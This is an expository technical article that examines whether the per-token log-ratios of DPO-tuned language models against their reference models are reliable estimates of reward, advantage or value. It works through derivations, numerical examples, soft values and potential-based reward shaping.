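# Are the per-token rewards implied by preference-tuned language models reliable value estimates?

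## Preference-tuned models and the per-token scores they yield

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, drawing each from the probabilities it assigns to every possible next token. After its initial training on web text, the model is a poor assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models respond to a prompt about the US president in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B Base names George W. Bush, then continues with text about executive orders, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, gives only his name and the dates of his two terms. Part of that further training is preference tuning, in which developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, a person or another model marks the better one, and training shifts the model's probabilities towards the kind of answer marked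 better.

After tuning, researchers can compare the tuned model with the reference model it started from. This gives a number for every token of any text, which is positive if tuning made the token more likely and negative if tuning made it less likely. Researchers often call these numbers implicit rewards. They use them to rank unfinished answers, steer generation and supply rewards for further training. All of these uses treat the number as an estimate of how much a token helps or harms the answer, though it is not obvious that a by-product of tuning should estimate this.

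### Writing as a decision process

The vocabulary for such estimates comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards which actions to take. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) describes text generation in these terms. The state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, and the action is the next token. A special end token closes the response. The model's policy is the set of probabilities with which it chooses the next token, and this choice is the only source of randomness. Because each new token is added to the end of the text, only one path leads to any state, whereas in chess different orders of moves can lead to the same position. The states therefore form a tree, with the prompt at the root and the complete responses at the tips.

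Suppose a model is halfway through an arithmetic problem, and a grader gives 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The *reward* is the number that a single action earns. Here the last token earns 1 or 0, and every other token earns 0. The *return* is the sum of the rewards from some point to the end, so a solution that ends correctly has a return of 1 from any point. The *value* of a state is the average return when a given policy finishes the text. If the model reaches the right answer from here six times in ten, the value is 0.6. The *Q-value* is the average return after a particular next token. If writing "+" leads to the right answer nine times in ten, its Q-value is 0.9. The *advantage* of a token is its Q-value minus the value of the state, so "+" has an advantage of 0.3. The value of a state is also the average of the Q-values of the possible next tokens, weighted by how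 often the policy picks each token. So if the only other option is "−" and the model picks each half the time, "−" must have a Q-value of 0.3 and an advantage of −0.3.

Value depends on who finishes the text. A stronger model might complete the same half-solution correctly 95 times in a hundred, and the half-solution would then have a value of 0.95 without a word of it changing. The advantage also takes a simple form in this setting. With no reward before the end and no chance in the step from one state to the next, a token's Q-value is just the value of the text with that token added, so the advantage is the change in value that the token brings about. (The general formula adds any reward earned on the spot. Work on language models usually does not discount later rewards.)

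Most preference tuning gives a single reward for the complete response. Developers can then ignore the individual token choices and treat the whole response as one action, which reinforcement learning calls a bandit problem. Lambert explains that methods without a learned value function give every token in a response the same credit, so decisive steps and mistakes are treated alike. A learned value function can assign them different credit, but in the standard algorithm it is another large model to train. Per-token scores that come from preference tuning without this extra model are therefore attractive.

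### From preferences to a reward

Getting from "this answer is better than that one" to a reward takes an assumption about judges. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$ and sets the probability that a judge prefers the chosen response $y_c$ to the rejected response $y_r$ at

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

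The function $\sigma$ turns any difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a three-point lead gives 95%. Because only differences matter, adding ten points to the score of every response to a prompt would not change any prediction.

The older route fits this score with an explicit reward model, a language model with a small extra layer, or head, that reads a complete response and outputs one number. Developers train it to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. They then use reinforcement learning to find a policy $\pi$ that maximizes

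$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The first term is the average reward over prompts and the policy's own responses. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Its KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the log of the policy's probability divided by the reference model's. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, so a smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further from its starting point to increase reward.

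*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a shortcut, now known as DPO, that needs neither the separate reward model nor the reinforcement learning. It rests on the fact that the objective above has an exact solution,

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The best policy takes the reference model's probability for each response, multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward, and divides by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

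$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The last term depends on the prompt alone, so it drops out whenever two responses to the same prompt meet in the Bradley-Terry formula. Put the model in training, $\pi_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$, in the place of the best policy, and write the part that remains as

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

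The DPO loss, which developers can minimize directly on the preference data, is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_c) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)\Big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_D$ is the average over the collection $D$ of preference pairs. The loss falls as the chosen response gains probability, relative to the reference model, against the rejected one. Pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round pull hardest on the parameters. Lambert reports that DPO remains in wide use because it is so simple, although in controlled comparisons it tends to come out slightly behind reinforcement learning.

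The quantity $\hat r_\theta(x,y)$ is the implicit reward of the response. One reason to expect it to carry information about reward is that the KL penalty is made of the same log-ratios. Training penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model, so a well-trained policy does so only where the reward outweighs the penalty. The penalty it has incurred therefore indicates the reward.

Implicit rewards can rank responses to the same prompt, but without more information they cannot rank responses to different prompts. For example, suppose a prompt has two possible responses with true rewards 1 and 0, the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and $\beta$ is 1. The optimal policy gives them probabilities of 0.731 and 0.269, so their implicit rewards are 0.38 and −0.62. The difference is still exactly 1, but each reward is 0.62 too low because the implicit reward omits the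 term $\beta\log Z(x)$, which depends on the prompt.

### One number per token

A model's probability for a whole response is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, each conditional on what came before. The log of a product is a sum of logs, so the implicit reward splits without remainder, as *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) writes out:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

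Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it, and $|y|$ is the number of tokens. Each term on the right is a token log-ratio. The prefix score at any point in the response is the sum of the token log-ratios up to that point, and the prefix score of the complete response is the implicit reward.

Suppose the tuned model gives a token a probability of 0.4, the reference model gives it 0.1, and $\beta$ = 0.1. The ratio is 4 and its natural log is 1.386, so multiplying by $\beta$ gives a token log-ratio of 0.139. If the next token has probability 0.25 under the tuned model and 0.5 under the reference model, its log-ratio is −0.069, and the prefix score falls to 0.069. A third token with the same probability under both models adds nothing. If the response ends there, its implicit reward is 0.069. Computing these scores takes one pass of each model over the text.

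The total does split into these per-token terms, but the claim that each term is the reward its token deserves needs a separate argument, since many other sets of numbers would add up to the same total. Current work often assumes this claim from the outset. *Se-DPO* (2026), which describes a variant of DPO that gives tokens unequal weight, introduces the token log-ratio as the token-level reward that DPO implicitly learns. Its measurements show that the scores change during training. The ranking of tokens by the size of their scores moved closer to the final ranking as training went on, but the overlap among the top fifth of tokens remained limited. Which tokens the scores pick out as most important therefore depends on the checkpoint used.

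A negative score also does not prove that a token did harm. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the token log-ratio, averaged over the reference model's choices at any state, equals minus $\beta$ times a KL divergence, so it cannot be positive. For the same reason, the average over the tuned model's choices cannot be negative. Text from the tuned model therefore tends to score higher than text from the reference model, whether or not it is better.

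Not every version of DPO fits a plain sum of per-token log-ratios. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) contrasts the standard loss with the variant it uses for the open model OLMo 2, which divides each response's log-ratio by the response's length and sets $\beta$ to 5.0. Each token's log-ratio therefore has a weight of 0.025 in a 200-token response and 0.1 in a 50-token response. Scores from two models trained with different recipes are not on a common scale.

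### Where the scores go to work

Explicit reward models judge complete responses, while process reward models score intermediate steps, such as the lines of a mathematical solution. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes process reward models trained on labels for each step, such as the human labels in the PRM800K dataset, from implicit ones trained without step labels. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) describes an implicit version built on log-ratios. Developers fit the sum of the log-ratios to a single label, right or wrong, for the whole solution, then use the partial sums to score the steps.

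Three methods commonly use scores during generation. Best-of-N sampling generates N complete responses and keeps the one with the highest score. It can use implicit rewards to compare finished answers to one prompt, which is the comparison DPO trains for. Beam search extends several partial responses in parallel and keeps only the best few after each extension, so it has to compare unfinished answers. Guided decoding changes a model's next-token choices as it writes, and relies on single-token scores from another source, often a different model.

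### What trust depends on

Three questions decide how far to trust the scores in any of these roles.

A preference-tuned model and its reference model together define an implicit reward for every complete response, and the score of a prefix should help predict the implicit rewards of the complete responses that could follow. The DPO loss does not train for this directly, because it is computed only on whole responses. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* describes the same gap in implicit process reward models as a mismatch between training, which fits full-length sums, and use, which scores prefixes. In theory, if reward comes only at the end and training reaches its exact optimum, each token log-ratio equals the change in soft value, a version of value weighted towards the best continuations. Actual training stops short of that optimum by an unknown amount.

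The implicit reward can differ from true quality. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* favours the implicit reward because it stays aligned with the policy throughout training, while a separate reward model does worse when the text drifts from the data it was trained on. This seems a weak argument, since a model and its implicit reward agree by construction, even where both are wrong. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) ranked a tuned model's answers by its own implicit reward and found that the preferred answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. In UltraFeedback, a standard preference dataset, the two lengths were nearly balanced. They call the implicit reward an imperfect proxy for human preferences and correct it with a length penalty. The preference data can also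 introduce a mismatch between reward and quality. Lambert notes that for the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, the chosen responses came from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a model in the same family with 0.6 billion. A reward fitted to such pairs learns to distinguish a large model's writing from a small one's, which often, but not always, matches the distinction between good and bad writing.

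Procedures that use the per-token scores do not always meet the assumptions of the theory. The derivation by Rafailov and colleagues assumes that both responses start from the same prompt and run to the end token. A beam search that discards a half-written answer does not meet these conditions, and neither does a decoder that adds one model's scores to another model's probabilities. Even potential-based shaping, the result that makes it safe to spread a reward over the tokens, guarantees that the best complete response stays the best only if the rewards are summed to the end of the response.

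## What the log-ratio equals when training succeeds

Rafailov and colleagues derived an exact meaning for a token's log-ratio by solving the tuning problem one token at a time, whereas the original DPO derivation treats a whole response as a single choice. Both derivations assume that training has found the exact optimum of the KL-penalized objective.

### Solving for one token

Let $s$ be the prompt and the text so far, $a$ a possible next token, and $s'$ the text with $a$ added. To keep the result general, let any token earn a reward $r(s,a)$, not just the last. Let $V(s)$ be the maximum, over all policies, of the expected future reward from $s$ minus β times the KL divergence over the remaining tokens. No reward or KL penalty remains after the end token, so $V$ is zero there, and we can calculate the other values backwards from the end.

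A policy that picks $a$ at $s$ collects $r(s,a)$ now and at best $V(s')$ later. Call the sum $Q(s,a)$. The policy has to choose probabilities $p(a)$ for the next token that maximize

$$\sum_a p(a)\Big[Q(s,a)-\beta\log\frac{p(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)}\Big].$$

This is the same problem as tuning on whole responses, with a token in place of the response and $Q$ in place of the reward. The solution has the same form:

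$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\beta},\qquad V(s)=\beta\log\sum_a\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}.$$

To check it, solve the first formula for $Q$ and put the result into the sum above. The sum becomes $V(s)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi^*)$, which is largest when $p$ equals $\pi^*$, and its largest value is $V(s)$. Taking logs of the first formula then gives the result:

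$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)}=Q(s,a)-V(s)=r(s,a)+V(s')-V(s).$$

So the token log-ratio of an ideally tuned model is the token's own reward plus the change in $V$, the soft value. (The added change has the form of potential-based shaping.)

### When reward comes only at the end

With a single reward for the complete response, it is simplest to count that reward $R$ as the soft value of the complete response, so that no token earns anything by itself. Every token log-ratio becomes $V(s')-V(s)$, the soft advantage. The formula for $V$ also becomes simpler. $e^{V(s)/\beta}$ is now the average of $e^{V(s')/\beta}$ over the reference model's next tokens, and an average of averages is just an average over complete continuations:

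$$V(s)=\beta\log\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)}\big[e^{R(y)/\beta}\big].$$

When one adds up the token log-ratios from the start of the response, the soft values in between cancel. With $x$ for the prompt and $s_t$ for the text after $t$ tokens,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{t}\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}=V(s_t)-V(x).$$

The prefix score is the soft value of the partial response minus the soft value of the prompt. For a complete response it is $R-V(x)$, where $V(x)=\beta\log Z(x)$, the term that drops out of the DPO loss.

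*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) writes the soft value in two equivalent forms. The first is the highest average reward, minus the KL penalty, that any policy can reach from the prefix. The second is the exponential average of the reward over the reference model's continuations. With the second form, one can estimate a prefix's soft value without any tuned model, by sampling continuations from the reference model and grading them.

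Cohen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Policy Optimization*, give a more intuitive reading of the log-ratio. They train on programming problems with a reward of 0 for a correct program and −1 for a wrong one, and treat $e^{R/\beta}$ as the probability that a hypothetical judge accepts the program. The judge accepts every correct program and, with β set to about 1/11.5, about one in 100,000 wrong ones. The ideal tuned model then produces programs as the reference model would if only accepted programs were kept. By Bayes' rule, a token's log-ratio is β times the log of the factor by which that token changes the chance of acceptance.

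The soft advantage therefore measures proportional change. A token that raises the chance of acceptance from 10% to 20% has the same soft advantage as one that raises it from 40% to 80%, about 0.06 at this β. If the reference model finishes the program, the ordinary advantages are 0.1 and 0.4.

All of this requires more than a low training loss. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) proves a version of the result for training on rewards and lists its conditions. The fit must be exact, the training data must cover every possible response, and the model must be able to represent the optimal policy. The model's choices must also fully determine the text, which is not the case when it uses tools with unpredictable outputs. Suppose a model must call a search tool, and the result brings a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. The tuned model and the reference model both give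 the call a probability of 1, so its log-ratio is 0 whatever the tool returns. Adding a constant to that log-ratio cannot match both rewards. With such tools, the correct soft value takes a plain average over the tool's outputs and an exponential average only over the model's own choices.

### Soft value and ordinary value

The soft value generally differs from the ordinary value, whether the reference model or the tuned model finishes the text. It is at least the average reward of the reference model's completions from the same prefix, because an exponential average is never below a plain one. It equals the average reward of the ideal tuned model's completions minus a KL penalty, so it never exceeds that average.

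For fixed rewards, the soft value approaches the reference model's mean reward as β grows, and the highest reward among all possible continuations as β shrinks towards zero. When β is small, $e^{R/\beta}$ is so much larger for the best continuation than for the others that the others hardly affect the average, even if the reference model rarely produces the best one.

Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write token A or token B after a prompt. Token A always leads to a reward of 0.6. Token B leads to a reward of 1 with probability 0.3 and to 0 otherwise. If the reference model finishes the text, the expected reward is 0.6 after A and 0.3 after B. The soft value after A is 0.6 at every β, because only one reward can follow. The soft value after B is $\beta\log(0.3\,e^{1/\beta}+0.7)$, which is 0.42 at β = 1 and 0.88 at β = 0.1. B therefore has the higher soft value when β is below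 about 0.38.

| β | Soft value after B | Mean reward after B if the tuned model finishes | Log-ratio of A | Log-ratio of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.09 | −0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.88 | 1.00 | −0.22 | 0.06 |

The right order depends on how the text is completed after the token. If the reference model finishes the text, A is better, and the scores at β = 0.1 give the wrong order. If the ideal tuned model for β = 0.1 finishes it, B is better, because that model reaches the good ending more than 999 times in 1,000. B is also better if a search samples enough continuations from the reference model and a perfect grader picks the best one. After B, the best of two samples has an average reward of 0.51, and the best of three has an average of 0.66.

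At β = 0.5, A scores higher than B, yet the tuned model would earn a reward of 0.76 after B and only 0.6 after A. The order differs because the tuned model has to move well away from the reference model's probabilities to earn 0.76 after B, and the soft value subtracts a KL penalty of 0.22 for this. Ranking A first is correct for someone who wants to maximize reward minus the KL penalty, but someone who wants only the reward and has already tuned the model should choose B.

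Optimizing the KL-regularized objective requires soft values. *Q♯* (2025) argues this against two earlier decoding methods that steer the reference model with its ordinary mean reward, and warns that they can produce both lower reward and a large KL divergence. In the A/B example at β = 0.1, steering with ordinary values puts 95% of the probability on A and reaches a total of 0.56 after the KL penalty, compared with an optimum of 0.82.

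The reversal also requires rewards with more than two levels. If every answer earns either 1 or 0, the soft value of a prefix is $\beta\log(1+p\,(e^{1/\beta}-1))$, where $p$ is the chance that the reference model completes the prefix correctly. This value rises with $p$ at any β, so exact soft values rank partial solutions to one problem in the same order as the reference model's success rates. Rewards for mathematics answers are often binary in this way. Rewards fitted to human preferences rarely are, because they take many levels. The order can then reverse between a dull continuation of reliable quality and a risky one, as it does for A and B.

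Even after perfect training, the same log-ratio formula can mean different things depending on the training method. Zhang describes a token-by-token alternative that multiplies the data-generating model's probabilities by $e^{A/\beta}$, where $A$ is the ordinary advantage when that same model finishes the text. At its optimum, the log-ratio against the data-generating model is the ordinary advantage minus a constant for each state. In the example, option A would then score 0.3 above option B at every β.

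### Reward, advantage or Q-value?

Researchers use conflicting names for these scores. *Se-DPO* calls the token log-ratio a token-level reward. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* presents the prefix score as an estimate of expected future return. *Free Process Rewards Without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls the prefix score a Q-value and the change in it a process reward. Cohen and colleagues remark that "process reward model" is a new name for advantage.

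"Soft advantage" is the best name for the log-ratio, and "reward" is misleading. Suppose an arithmetic solution has already reached the right answer and lacks only its end token. In the original problem, the end token earns the whole reward of 1, but its log-ratio in the ideal tuned model is about 0 because the outcome was no longer in doubt. A token early in the solution that made the right answer likely has a large positive log-ratio, even though it earns no reward. One can still use the log-ratios as rewards in further training, but they are then a new set of rewards that gives the same ranking of complete responses to a prompt.

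The prefix score is not an expected return either. Before the first token, it is 0 for every prompt, however often the model solves the problem. It can also be negative, which is impossible for an expected return when all rewards are 0 or 1. It becomes a soft Q-value only after one adds the soft value of the prompt, and even a soft Q-value is not a plain average of returns.

A language model's logits are the raw numbers it computes for all possible next tokens before turning them into probabilities. Rafailov and colleagues also show that the logits of any language model form an optimal soft Q-function for some reward. At a temperature of β, the model's probabilities are proportional to $e^{\text{logit}/\beta}$, and the optimal policy has the same form if we count $\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)$ as part of $Q(s,a)$. This result is correct, but it is weaker than the title of their paper,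 which calls the language model "secretly a Q-function", might suggest.

This $Q$ is limited because it mixes the expected reward with the reference model's probabilities. Suppose that in the A/B example the reference model writes A 99% of the time and B 1%. At β = 0.1, the $Q$ without the reference term is 0.60 for A and 0.88 for B. With the reference term, it is 0.60 for A and 0.42 for B. The tuned model still writes A about 86% of the time, although tuning has raised B from 1% to 14%. So the logits rank A above B, and only the log-ratios match the order of the soft values, with B above A.

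Another problem is that the softmax, which turns logits into probabilities, gives the same output when a constant is added to every logit. At β = 1, logits of 2 and 1 give probabilities of 73% and 27%, and so do logits of 7 and 6. But if the logits are read as Q-values, the position is worth 5 points more with the second pair. Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that the sequence of values along a response may not be smooth as a result.

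Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, extend the claim to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. They write each logit as a Q-value plus a term that depends only on the state, so the logits can rank the possible next tokens at a given point in the text. To compare different points, they assume that this extra term varies less between most states than the value does. Their support for reading the logits this way is indirect. The fine-tuning loss depends only on the probabilities, so it gives no reason for the assumption to hold.

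### An identity that holds for any two models

So far the scores belonged to an ideally tuned model. Yuan and colleagues prove something that needs no training at all. Take any two language models $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and write $r_\theta(y)$ for the implicit reward of a complete response, leaving the prompt out of the notation. Their Proposition 3.1 states that the prefix score after $t$ tokens is

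$$q_\theta(y_{\le t})=\beta\log\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid y_{\le t})}\big[e^{r_\theta(y)/\beta}\big].$$

Yuan and colleagues use induction from the last token backwards, but a direct proof takes a few lines. By definition $e^{r_\theta(y)/\beta}$ is the ratio $\pi_\theta(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$. Split each response into the prefix $y_{\le t}$ and a continuation $z$. The average is then

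$$\sum_z \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z\mid y_{\le t})\,\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\le t})\,\pi_\theta(z\mid y_{\le t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{\le t})\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z\mid y_{\le t})}=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\le t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{\le t})}\sum_z\pi_\theta(z\mid y_{\le t}).$$

The reference model's probabilities for the continuation cancel, and the last sum is 1. Taking β times the log leaves the prefix score. The proof assumes only that the reference model gives nonzero probability to everything $\pi_\theta$ might write, and that $\pi_\theta$ always finishes its responses.

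The proof uses no preferences, labels or facts about quality, so the identity holds whatever data the model was tuned on. For example, it holds exactly for a model trained on a preference dataset and for one trained on the same dataset with every label swapped, although the second has learned to prefer the worse answers. The proposition shows that the prefix scores agree with the model's own implicit reward for complete responses, but not that this reward is right.

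Cohen and colleagues reach the same conclusion by a different argument. They show that, for any setting of the parameters, the scores satisfy the consistency equations for soft values at every step before the last, so an error can become visible only at the last step, where the true reward is given. Zhang cautions that the log-ratios of a partly trained model need not satisfy these equations. The two claims are compatible because Zhang means the equations with the true reward, while Cohen and colleagues mean those with the model's own reward. Cohen and colleagues also prove a converse. If the score of every complete response, plus the correct constant for the prompt, equals its true reward, then the score of every prefix is also correct, without separate training on prefixes.

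That guarantee covers every possible response, but training uses very few of them. An experiment in the same paper suggests that this limitation matters. In 50,000 trajectories, Cohen and colleagues estimated the chance of success at points where it changed sharply, using ten new continuations per point. Training the prefix scores towards these estimates significantly improved results on programming problems. Training on the same continuations with only their final outcomes did no better than the baseline. The extra targets could not have helped if fitting the outcomes had already made the prefix scores exact.

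In *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value*, Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn against trusting a score because of its form. Their scores compare one model's token probabilities under a helpful hint with its probabilities under a misleading one. For gpt-oss-20b on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the average token score separated correct from incorrect solutions no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.505. (AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct solution scores above a randomly chosen incorrect one.) A related score for Qwen3-8B on biology questions, with the gold answer as the hint, reached an AUC of 0.81 to 0.92. Neither model was a DPO model, so these results do not measure DPO scores, but they show that log-ratios can range from useless to quite good. Nguyen and colleagues add that even for an ideally tuned model, the soft values are those of the reward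 that the tuning optimized, which may differ from success at the task.

Yuan and colleagues go further than their proposition allows when they call the prefix score an "exact expectation" of the outcome reward. It is an exponential average, and it equals the expectation only if all continuations have the same reward or in the limit of large β. Their Proposition 3.2 gives the bounds:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid y_{\le t})}\big[r_\theta(y)\big]\;\le\;q_\theta(y_{\le t})\;\le\;\max_{y\mid y_{\le t}}r_\theta(y).$$

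They argue from this that the score could be more accurate than either of the usual ways to label a step by sampling. In their view, using the share of continuations that succeed gives too low a figure, because a weak model misses solutions that exist, and labelling the step as good if any continuation succeeds gives too high a figure. A number between the two might avoid both errors, but the bounds do not show that it does. They contain the model's own implicit reward $r_\theta$ rather than true correctness, so if the model overrates a whole family of answers, both bounds and the score between them are too high.

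When β is small, even rare errors can noticeably change the exponential average. Suppose every continuation of a prefix should get a reward of 0, but the model wrongly gives one in a thousand a reward of 1. At β = 0.1, this raises the exponential average by 0.31, but the plain average by only 0.001.

The limits in β describe what happens when β changes and the rewards stay fixed, which requires a different tuned model for each β. For a given pair of models, β only multiplies all their scores by the same number. If the scores favour risky continuations, entering a larger β in the formula will not move them towards the mean, because that requires a model trained with a larger β.

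### Why scores from different prompts do not compare

The log-ratio omits the prompt constant $V(x)$, so one can't use it to compare answers to different prompts, whether complete or partial. Partial answers to the same prompt all lack the same $V(x)$, so one can compare them even when their lengths differ.

With right-or-wrong rewards and a small β, the prefix score is very nearly β times the log of the ratio of the reference model's chance of success from the prefix to its chance from the prompt. For example, Yuan and colleagues used β = 0.05. If the reference model solves an easy problem nine times in ten and a hard one once in a hundred, a complete correct answer should receive a reward of 1 on both, but at this β it scores 0.005 on the easy problem and 0.23 on the hard one.

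The scores can rank partial answers in the wrong order. A half-finished solution to the easy problem with a 50% chance of success scores −0.03, because its chance is lower than it was at the prompt, while a half-finished solution to the hard problem with a 5% chance scores 0.08. A program that divided its computation among many problems and dropped the lowest-scoring partial answers would discard the solution more likely to succeed. Any fixed threshold, such as "keep every solution that scores above 0.1", has the same problem.

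Single-token log-ratios are even more limited. Each one subtracts the soft value of its starting point, so it can rank only the possible next tokens at that point. A token with a score of 0.1 in a nearly hopeless solution may leave the solution in a far worse state than a token with a score of 0 in a good one. Recovering absolute Q-values also requires the soft value of the state, as Zhang notes.

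One could estimate the missing constant. Before training, Cohen and colleagues sampled 800 programs per prompt from the reference model and used the share that were correct to calculate the prompt's soft value. They note that the log biases the estimate, though the bias disappears with enough samples. The estimate is less reliable for hard prompts. With rewards of 0 and −1 and their β, it is −0.58 if one of the 800 programs is correct and −1 if none is, so a single lucky sample moves it by 0.42. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) uses the same kind of estimate and shows that, as β shrinks, it approaches the best reward among the samples and so depends on how many there are.

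Leaving out the constant may also harm training. Yuan and colleagues' simplest loss raises the implicit reward of each correct solution and lowers that of each wrong one, with no term for the prompt. But a model cannot raise the probability of every solution to a prompt, because the probabilities must sum to one. If the reference model is already right nine times in ten, training can raise the total probability of correct solutions by a factor of at most 1.11. Cohen and colleagues suspect that the missing constant, together with the different loss, is why models trained this way were poor at generating solutions themselves.

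Nguyen and colleagues observe that if the scoring model also reads a hint, the constant depends on both the prompt and the hint, so a single prompt can have more than one constant. The constant cancels when all the answers being compared share a hint. If each answer has its own feedback as the hint, the constants may differ, so scores can differ because of the feedback alone.

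## When spreading reward over tokens is harmless

Token log-ratios split a response's single reward into a smaller reward for each token. A developer who trains or searches with these token rewards wants the same responses to remain the best. A theorem from 1999 gives conditions under which they do, but several common uses of token rewards don't meet its conditions.

### The shaping theorem

Extra rewards for progress can speed up learning, but they can also change what the learner should do. If a learner earns a bonus each time it enters a promising area and loses nothing when it leaves, its best plan may be to walk in and out forever. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. Choose any function $\Phi$, the potential, that gives each state a number. Then add to the reward for each step from $s$ to $s'$ the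 amount

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is the weight of a reward one step later relative to a reward now, and equals 1 if there is no discounting. The learner gains reward when the potential $\Phi$ rises and loses reward when it falls. For any $\Phi$, exactly the same policies are optimal with the bonus as without it. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the problem, any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy optimal.

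Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives a proof for tasks that end, as text does. Let an episode pass through the states $s_0,\dots,s_N$, and let $U$ be its return without the bonus. With the bonus, the return is

$$U_\Phi=U+\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\gamma^i\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{i+1})-\Phi(s_i)\big)=U+\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0).$$

Every potential in between appears twice with the same power of $\gamma$, once with a plus sign when the episode enters the state and once with a minus sign when it leaves. Only the two ends survive. $\Phi(s_0)$ depends on the prompt alone, so it lowers the return of every response to that prompt equally. $\Phi(s_N)$ depends on the finished response and can change the ranking, so Grześ requires it to be zero wherever an episode stops. (Without discounting, any constant shared by all responses to the prompt would also do.)

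Grześ's counterexample has two endings. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a state with a potential of 0, the shaped rewards are $1000\gamma$ and $100+10\gamma$, so the first ending gets the higher shaped reward, despite its lower original reward, whenever $\gamma$ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. Grześ notes that stopping after a fixed number of steps creates the same problem, because whatever state the episode has reached then counts as an ending. A token limit stops a language model's response in the same way.

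Adding log-ratios to a reward can easily break this condition. Suppose a developer grades mathematics answers 1 or 0 and adds the token log-ratios of a tuned model as a bonus. A right answer with an implicit reward of −0.3 now totals 0.7, and a wrong answer with an implicit reward of 0.9 totals 0.9. The wrong answer scores higher because the bonus acts as a second reward. The prefix score is a harmless potential only if the developer sets it to zero at the end token. The last step then subtracts everything the earlier tokens added, and the totals return to 1 and 0.

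*RED* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to an explicit reward model. It runs the reward model on every prefix and gives each token the change in score. The changes add up to the score of the complete response minus the score of the bare prompt, so the best response stays the best. In the paper's example, a model is asked whether Walt Disney created Mickey Mouse, and most of the credit moves from the end token to the word "Yes". The theorem holds for any potential, so it applies even if the reward model's scores for half-sentences are poor.

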